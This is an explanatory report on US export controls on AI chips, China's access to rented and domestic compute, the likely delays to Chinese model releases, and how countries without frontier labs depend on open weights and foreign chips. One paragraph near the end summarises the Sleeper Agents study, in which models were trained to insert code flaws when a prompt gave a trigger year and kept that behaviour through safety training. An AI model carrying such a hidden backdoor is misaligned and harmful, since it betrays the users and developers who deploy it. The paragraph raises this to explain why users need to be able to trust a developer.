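| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is raising money to expand |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Cannot buy the most advanced type |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Local suppliers cover some steps |

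Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, is the hardest step to replace. The smallest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3. The best machines that SMIC can use have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives 43 nanometres. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives 12. SMIC gets below 43 by splitting a pattern over several exposures. Each one takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so SMIC produces fewer working chips.

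The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) relay an estimate from Chinese contacts that a usable domestic version is about five years away.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. To produce each token, the processor must read the weights it needs from this memory. At 4 terabytes a second, reading 50 gigabytes of weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits a single user to 80 tokens a second however fast the processor is. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, including sales by the two South Korean makers. The United States could restrict the South Korean sales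 because both companies use American machines, and the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Huawei had been buying most of its high-bandwidth memory from Samsung.

### American rules from 2022 to the H200 opening

American policy has tightened unevenly, with one large reversal.

- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.
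- **October 2023:** A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), ended sales of the H800. It also required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 for China.
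- **December 2024:** The controls on high-bandwidth memory followed.
- **January to May 2025:** The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, and the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- **April to July 2025:** The government stopped sales of the H20, then said it would allow them again.
- **January 2026:** The government opened a route for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

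Before January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse licences to export H200 chips to China, but they now consider applications case by case. The rule in the Federal Register limits a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number it has shipped to US customers. Buyers must also keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials still presume refusal for re-exports of the same chips from a third country, and a 25 per cent duty applies to chips that pass through the United States.

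The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expected these sales to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubted that the sales would keep China using American chips, because Beijing can approve imports selectively or make companies buy domestic chips as well. Beijing had already limited demand in November 2025 by barring state-funded data centres less than 30 per cent complete from acquiring foreign chips, according to FDD (2025). Part of the shortage therefore results from China's own policy, which is meant to give Huawei and its Chinese rivals a market.

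### Renting chips in other countries

A company that can't import a chip can use one over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the legal basis for this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely is not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

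In one such deal, which became public through a company's filings, the British data-centre company Nscale gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The customer was a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring, which supplied 73 per cent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

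Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could also buy chips outright between May 2025, when the US government dropped the worldwide system, and the end of May 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department then said it would enforce the licence requirement for these subsidiaries, but it let data centres keep using the chips they had. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) estimates that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies in this period.

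### The rule of November 2026

The new rule targets rented computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and a local subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

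The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. A B200's TPP is about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. ByteDance's chips in Norway total about six times the threshold.

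A developer can still do useful work below that limit. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take nearly five months on 760 chips of the same speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute limit in China's draft export controls, is 30 times larger and would take 12 years on those chips. A developer with 760 chips could therefore fine-tune models and run many experiments, but could not pretrain at the frontier.

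A developer might rent just under the limit in several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole. It also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Sites that are not networked together could avoid being counted as one. They would suit a developer that needs to serve users in several regions, but not one doing a large pretraining run, which needs chips that exchange data constantly.

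Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two further provisions. Exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies, subject to monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the rule on remote access. That exemption will be hard to police at a company like ByteDance, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

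The rule's stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers reacted within days. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites people in the trade who describe offers of thousands of B300s, many meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centres began looking for American tenants. One index of B300 rents fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times.

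The rule was only partly responsible for tighter access to chips. A week before it appeared, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was requiring partners to keep 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. The black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. B300 servers were still for sale in Shenzhen's grey market even after the rule took effect.

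### Where a shortage hurts

A chip shortage limits pretraining most directly. A developer with half the chips needs about twice the time, or must train a smaller model on less text. It can't easily make up the difference with spare chips scattered over several sites, because pretraining uses thousands of chips that work on one calculation and exchange results at every step.

When chips are short, experiments are the easiest thing to cut, but losing them may do the most harm. Cottier estimates that the final training run accounted for only a quarter of the spending on compute for GPT-3, and trial runs for the rest. A developer that skips trials saves chips but risks choosing a worse design. It may also miss effects that appear only at scale, like those in Microsoft's comparison of data mixtures.

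Reinforcement learning is more flexible. Microsoft used 84 per cent of the chips in its largest jobs to generate answers and the rest to update the weights. Machines can generate answers to different questions with little communication, so a developer can move this work to slower domestic chips or to several smaller sites. Slow chips still delay each round of training, especially when a single attempt at a task lasts hours.

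Serving users also takes chips that a developer could use for training. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so once users have consumed three times as many tokens as the developer trained on, serving them has taken about as much arithmetic as pretraining. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches that point when users have consumed 60 trillion. When Moonshot stopped taking subscribers days after unveiling Kimi K3, it gave up revenue that could have paid for more computing. Such lost sales matter because, according to Graylin and colleagues, text services earn little inside China and foreign demand drives Chinese laboratories' growth.

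A chip shortage also takes up engineers' time, because they have to adapt models to unfamiliar chips. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that the shortage leaves less computing power for safety tests too. They have an interest in making that argument, but safety tests do use chips that could otherwise be used for products.

### What Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply

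Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Practitioners in Shanghai estimated that they are roughly two generations behind the best foreign chips, and one rated them "less than H100". The chipmakers' published specifications support this.

| Chip | First available | Memory | Memory speed | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 2.0 quadrillion |
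| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2.0 quadrillion |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | About 4.5 quadrillion |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 quadrillion |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2 quadrillion (2025 plan) |

Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT training chip forward by three quarters but admits that it can't meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). If Huawei delivers the chip, it will match the memory of Nvidia's B300 but do less than half as much arithmetic. The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

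Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in 160 cabinets. Each chip can perform 1 quadrillion operations per second, so the system's peak speed equals that of about 1,800 Nvidia B300s, which would fill about 25 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Graylin considers this approach an expensive but workable way to train models and a less effective way to lower the cost of each token served. Huawei showed the system in July, and the full version is due in the last quarter of 2026.

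Zhipu has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, according to Triolo. Triolo also relays an allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in South-East Asia. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei first, and to move large pretraining runs only once Huawei's new system has proved reliable or Nvidia's chips become too hard to get.

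Output is as much of a problem as quality. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice the number for 2025. Together, those 600,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 470,000 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's production would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and about 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because he expected Nvidia's output to grow faster than Huawei's.

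Chinese makers can win their home market without closing that gap. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects the two companies to dominate that market as Nvidia retreats. A larger share of a market that Nvidia can barely enter is a poor measure of total supply.

The best-known estimate of national shares of AI computing power is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and both countries have built many data centres since. It also counted machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia or Norway counted towards those countries' shares. The new rule affects these chips rented abroad.

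### Moonshot's forecast and a simple model of the delay

Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the wait to at least a year, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. That would push its next major model from January 2027 to July 2027 or later.

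Zhipu had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, adding to a delay caused partly by safeguards against distillation.

A longer interval raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose that a model is r months behind when it comes out and that the next arrives T months later. The lag rises steadily from r to r + T, so

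average lag = r + T/2

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier at release. If each new model starts two months behind and releases are six months apart, users are five months behind on average. If releases are 12 months apart, the average rises to eight months, and users are 14 months behind just before the next release.

This calculation assumes regular releases, steady progress at the closed frontier, no updates between major models and no better open-weight model from anyone else. It also assumes that Moonshot still gets within two months of the frontier with each release. The result would change considerably under different assumptions.

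| Assumptions | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Release every 6 months, 2 months behind | 5 months |
| Release every 12 months, 2 months behind | 8 months |
| Release every 12 months, 4 months behind | 10 months |
| Release every 12 months, with an update halfway that restores the 2-month lag | 5 months |
| Release every 12 months, while other developers keep open models at most 8 months behind | 6.5 months |

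The update in the fourth row is realistic, since Moonshot gave K3 more post-training and released it as K3.1 Pro about three months after the original. Post-training needs less computing than training a new base model and suits domestic chips better. But each round may bring smaller gains, so an update might not bring the lag back to two months.

The assumption of a constant two-month lag is optimistic for Moonshot. To keep the lag at two months, each yearly release has to cover a full year of frontier progress. If Moonshot can manage only six months' worth, its next model comes out eight months behind the frontier, and its lag over the following year averages 14 months.

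The forecast describes a complete loss of overseas access, but the rule requires a licence, exempts smaller amounts of computing and gives existing services until February. Moonshot may also get H200s, domestic chips or smuggled ones. A doubled interval is therefore closer to a bad case than to a central estimate.

### Did scarcity make Chinese models efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that they led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek is the clearest example. Because the H800 exchanged data slowly, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and arranged V3's training so that calculation and data transfer overlapped. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted chips.

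A newer example is GLM-5.4. Zhipu says the model's new design lets it match models three to four times its size, which would greatly help anyone short of hardware. At 4.25 bits per weight, the format of Kimi K3's download, GLM-5.4's 750 billion weights take up about 400 gigabytes and fit in a server with eight H100s. A model four times as large, with three trillion weights, takes up about 1,600 gigabytes and needs a B300 server.

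But the saving is in memory. The arithmetic for each token depends on how many weights are active, and the compute needed to build the model depends on how long Zhipu trained it. Zhipu also avoided a new pretraining run by building GLM-5.4 on an existing model. It was still preparing GLM-5.5 at roughly 3 trillion parameters, which suggests that its engineers expect a larger model to offer benefits that the new design doesn't.

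Efficient designs also come from developers who can buy any chip they can afford. Muon, multi-token prediction and LatentMoE all came from American researchers or companies. Every developer runs short of computing at some scale, and efficient designs save them money.

Greater efficiency also doesn't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, because effective training depends on efficiency multiplied by the number of chips. Moonshot estimated that it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. If it had lost half its chips at the same time, it could have done only 1.25 times as much effective training as before, instead of 2.5 times as much.

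Chinese developers' success so far is also weak evidence that they can manage with domestic hardware, because many of them had foreign chips. Graylin reports that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware accessed through partners abroad. Graylin thinks export controls do hinder frontier development, but that Chinese developers have adapted so thoroughly that tightening the controls further will achieve less. Supporters answer that the controls were meant to create the two-generation gap and the extra engineering work, and that a Chinese equivalent of the H200 could arrive as late as 2028, according to congressional projections. Critics reply that the workarounds will remain even if a later administration drops the controls.

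### How to tell whether the rule works

Falling rents and chips offered for resale show that sellers expect to lose Chinese customers, but Chinese developers may not be training less, since they can replace a lost contract in Malaysia with domestic chips or an undisclosed supplier. Licence decisions after 17 February will be better evidence. If officials approve most applications, the rule will mainly add paperwork and improve records of who uses the chips.

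The rule's stated aim is to limit training, so the best measure of its effect is when new Chinese base models appear and how far behind they are. One late model would prove little. If Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all slow down while Amazon and Mistral keep their pace, limited access to chips becomes a more likely cause than a sudden acceleration of the closed frontier. But tighter safeguards against distillation would produce the same pattern, because they also affect Chinese developers most.

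Comparing ByteDance with other Chinese developers can help separate the effects of lost computing power from those of safeguards against distillation. ByteDance has rented large numbers of chips abroad but reportedly forbids distillation. If progress on its language models slows along with the others, lost computing power is the better explanation. If progress slows only at the companies accused of distillation, the safeguards probably had more effect.

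A strong base model pretrained entirely on Huawei's chips would be evidence against the rule, particularly if Huawei could supply enough chips for several developers to do the same. It would mean that American control over rented chips had delayed Chinese developers without keeping them dependent on those chips.

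## What can countries and companies without a frontier laboratory rely on?

Countries and companies without a frontier laboratory can rely on the weights they have saved and the chips they have installed. Both should remain usable for several years, but staying close to the frontier takes new models and new chips. The best new open-weight models come mostly from China, and the best chips come from American designers.

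### Where the chips and the models come from

Countries other than the United States and China hosted about 10 per cent of the computing power in the March 2025 dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Researchers at the University of Oxford found AI-specialised data centres in only 32 countries that year. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations could use for AI work.

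The table lists some large installations and orders elsewhere, as their operators, Nvidia or the American government announced them. All the chips are Nvidia's.

| Place | Chips | Position when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Alps, a public supercomputer) | 10,752 GH200 | In use since 2024 |
| Germany (JUPITER, a public supercomputer) | About 24,000 GH200 | Opened in September 2025 |
| France (Mistral) | 18,000 Grace Blackwell | Planned in June 2025 |
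| South Korea (government and companies) | More than 260,000 of several types | Planned in October 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 each | Exports approved in November 2025 |

China is the main supplier of open-weight models. In August 2026, four of the five best were Chinese, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from a Bank of Finland research institute. It also reports that European companies, including Siemens, have tried Chinese models in their own systems. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. American developers have released stronger models since then, and Amazon's Ergo would now be a reasonable substitute for a country or company that lost access to new Chinese models.

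### Southeast Asia's data-centre hosts

Malaysia has a large data-centre industry but limited control over who can use it. Many data centres there and in Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia depend on the Chinese customers that the American rule of November 2026 targets.

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45 per cent. These estimates overstate how much business the rule threatens, because they cover all kinds of data centres, including some that mainly serve online shops and social media.

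Local lenders also stand to lose. Borrowers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023, and Southeast Asian banks supplied 31 per cent of that, more than European or Chinese banks. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, or 35 per cent of the national total. A property consultant there said that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity operators had signed for across the region might never materialise.

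Hosts are looking for new customers in the United States and Western Europe, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Even after November's fall, the rent for a B300 chip was well above the $4.55 an hour of a year earlier, so a host that finds another customer can still do well. American cloud companies are the obvious candidates, since the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Local companies may also find cheap capacity for a while.

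Host governments have little room to refuse. On 24 November the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related firms over suspected diversion of chips. Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators told not to host or serve any of the seven.

China would lose computing power too. Garcia Herrero cites estimates that rented foreign chips make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026, and that two thirds of this foreign demand goes to Southeast Asia. The region would therefore account for about 15 per cent of China's total.

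### Switzerland's fully open model

In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild the training data, so another group could repeat the whole training process.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) estimates that pretraining the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. That would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The estimate excludes failures and restarts, so a realistic plan would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours, or about $18 million.

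Training Apertus took about twice as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3, on almost the same amount of text, yet Apertus has never been near the frontier. Part of the reason is that Apertus uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so V3 can store more knowledge with less arithmetic per token. The Swiss team also had aims that DeepSeek did not, so it removed documents whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and devoted about 40 per cent of the text to languages other than English.

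Post-training was another weakness. The 2025 report lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers as future work, although DeepSeek had published R1 eight months earlier. Apertus 1.5 added reasoning, according to the project page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* dates that version to 29 July 2026, 18 months after R1. A public project can read about a new published method as soon as anyone else, but it may have too few people to apply it quickly.

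People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Commercial laboratories collect feedback from real-world use every day. The Apertus researchers first received such feedback directly when the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, in September (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*).

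### Singapore's adapted models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It started by training its own models. In 2023 it trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in 22 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. It then switched to adapting other developers' models, first Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and then, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen.

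Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. For one version of its language model, AI Singapore continued the pretraining of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for about ten days on 64 H100s. That is 15,360 chip-hours, or about $31,000 at $2 an hour. Staff, data and testing account for most of the expense, and the Singapore government set aside S$70 million for its wider language-model programme in 2023. For the Qwen version, AI Singapore added about 100 billion tokens of regional text, less than 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba had trained the original model.

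At launch, the Qwen version ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore helped build those tests, and a high score on them doesn't mean the model is competitive at programming or science. But the programme has shown that it can change suppliers. It was able to move from Llama to Qwen without starting again because its regional text and tests work with any base model.

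### South Korea's national competition

South Korea wants its own models, so in June 2025 the government launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, which it supplies with chips, and it eliminates the weakest at each stage. The teams are also judged on how independently they develop their models. Naver, the country's largest internet company, dropped out in January 2026 after using a vision component from Alibaba's Qwen.

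Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The government planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Renting 1,000 B200s for six months would cost about $35 million at the November price of $1,534 a day for eight. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Apertus needed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take three and a half years.

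The judges eliminated the start-up Motif, although it had the best test results. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). It ranked tenth in the world, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry said that Motif did worse on usability. LG has argued that its modest progress reflects a deliberate move to a much larger model. Its co-head said in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026) that small models could not close the gap with the biggest technology companies.

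South Korea's government now doubts that the competition is enough. In August a vice-minister said that the gap with the leaders had narrowed, but by October officials conceded that rapid progress abroad had made the original goal harder to reach. They plan to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). At November prices, that whole sum would rent between 37,000 and 56,000 Nvidia B300 chips for a year.

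Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, defends having separate programmes for a frontier model and a national model. He argues that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind, while many industries need cheaper, faster and more specialised models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the national one with few users. Demand for small models in other countries supports Bae's argument, but foreign open-weight models already meet much of that demand for free, so the national model's prospects depend heavily on price.

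### Mistral in Europe

Mistral, a private European company, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML. That December it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 675 billion parameters and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Large 4 followed in October 2026. Mistral also sells hosted access and private installations, so it can fund new models with revenue from customers as well as money from investors.

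Mistral's models have trailed the leaders, including more than 20 Chinese open-weight models in Lambert's comparison that month. The company has also kept some models closed, such as Medium 3 in 2025. A European customer that wants downloadable weights therefore depends on Mistral's commercial choices, much as it would on Alibaba's.

### Three shocks

If any one of three things stopped (new open releases, chip deliveries or hosted access), what still worked would depend partly on how long chips last. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips. If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody could replace it, an owner of 1,000 chips would have about 830 left after two years. Technicians can fix many such faults, though they would eventually run out of spare parts. Large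 cloud companies typically expect servers to last five or six years.

| Shock | After one month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| New open releases stop | Evidence: saved models work as before. People kept running WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. | Inference: saved models still run but are about 36 index points behind the closed frontier, up from 8. They remain good for translation and poor for programming. |
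| Chip deliveries stop | Evidence: installed chips work as before. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after sales to China ended. | Inference: more than four fifths of the chips still run, but total capacity has shrunk and the newest open models may not fit on them. |
| Hosted access is withdrawn | Evidence: customers lose the model at once, as foreigners lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Inference: those with spare chips or another host switch to an open-weight model. | Inference: most users have moved to open-weight models, several months behind the frontier. Followers can no longer learn from closed models' answers. |

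Losing hosted access would do the most damage in the first month, because a company without chips cannot buy them quickly. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources that Stan cites. Losing chip deliveries would hurt more later, as new models outgrow existing servers. An eight-chip H200 server, a top server when it came out in 2024, already can't hold the standard download of Kimi K3.

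The shocks could also happen at the same time. The United States can restrict both chips and hosted American models, so a country in a serious dispute with Washington might lose access to both. It would then have to run the model weights it had saved on the chips it had already installed, and could run new Chinese models only if they fitted on those chips.

### Insurance or another form of dependence?

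Supporters of open weights see them as protection against suppliers cutting off access. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. No foreign company can end the project by closing an account, and the broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

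Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times that start-ups and research institutions around the world have become dependent on cheap Chinese models. If Beijing cut off new releases, she writes, these users might suffer even more than China's own AI industry.

The disagreement is largely about whether the loss that matters is losing current models or losing access to new ones. A hospital or bank with saved weights can keep the service it has today, but a start-up that must match its rivals' models still depends on whoever releases the next model.

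A country also needs chips to run the weights it has stored, and without them it has much less protection. Suppose a million office workers each use 100,000 tokens a day, and a server with eight B300s generates 5,000 tokens a second. The country would need about 230 servers, or 1,850 chips, if the work were spread evenly over 24 hours. If everyone worked the same eight hours, it would need three times as many.

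Users must also trust the developer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown such a hidden trigger in a leading Chinese model. Users can't rule one out by testing, but researchers who have the weights can at least look for one.

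Some critics worry that free foreign models discourage countries from learning to build their own. AI Singapore did switch from pretraining models to adapting existing ones, but this gave it stronger models for its languages. For most small countries, the realistic alternative to a Chinese or American open model is a hosted model, which leaves them more exposed.

Relying on foreign weights is less risky than relying on foreign chips. Several companies in at least four countries release strong open-weight models, and users can keep copies indefinitely at almost no cost. Chips wear out, cost far more to stockpile and come mainly from one company.

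### What could reduce the dependence?

Keeping copies of open-weight models is the cheapest precaution. Kimi K3's files fit on an ordinary hard drive. An archive also needs the software that runs each model, because models often run well only with particular versions of it. The Apertus team had sporadic crashes caused by a bug in one software package and slowdowns caused by mismatched versions of another. Whoever keeps the archive should save a tested set of programs with each model and practise running them. Licences can also limit how stored copies are used. A national cloud company, for example, might need Moonshot's agreement before selling access to its copy of Kimi K3.

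Shared public computers give researchers more chips than a university could afford, but training a large model on one is difficult. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how preparing training text for the Swiss model Apertus slowed file access for other scientists. The project's web requests also set off alarms at internet providers because they looked like an attack. The engineers fixed these problems and can reuse what they learned, which may be as valuable to Switzerland as the model.

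Scale remains a limit. At the pace of the realistic Apertus plan, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all 10,752 chips in Alps for about 17 months, leaving none for other scientists. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. At the same pace per chip, one gigafactory could finish the run in about 55 days. Its operator would still have to buy the chips, most likely from Nvidia.

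Finding a different chip supplier is harder than finding a different model. AMD and Google are American, like Nvidia. Huawei can't meet demand in China, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using its Ascend chips could breach American export controls. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip designer, but TSMC makes FuriosaAI's chips in Taiwan. These alternatives protect a country from Nvidia's prices and delays much better than from American law.

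Countries could also train models together. Three countries with 1,000 B200s each could pool them for a training run three times as large as any could do alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, tripling the compute is a one-time gain equal to eight to ten months of the leaders' growth. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the chips, which languages to favour and who may use the resulting model.

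Sharing data and tests is easier, since each country can keep its own copy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has urged South Korea to avoid paying twice for datasets in its two programmes, and countries can save money in the same way by sharing theirs. The Swiss AI Initiative held a summit on global collaboration for builders of open-source models in September 2026. Such partners can already start from Apertus, which includes a complete set of training tools and text-processing scripts for more than 1,800 languages.
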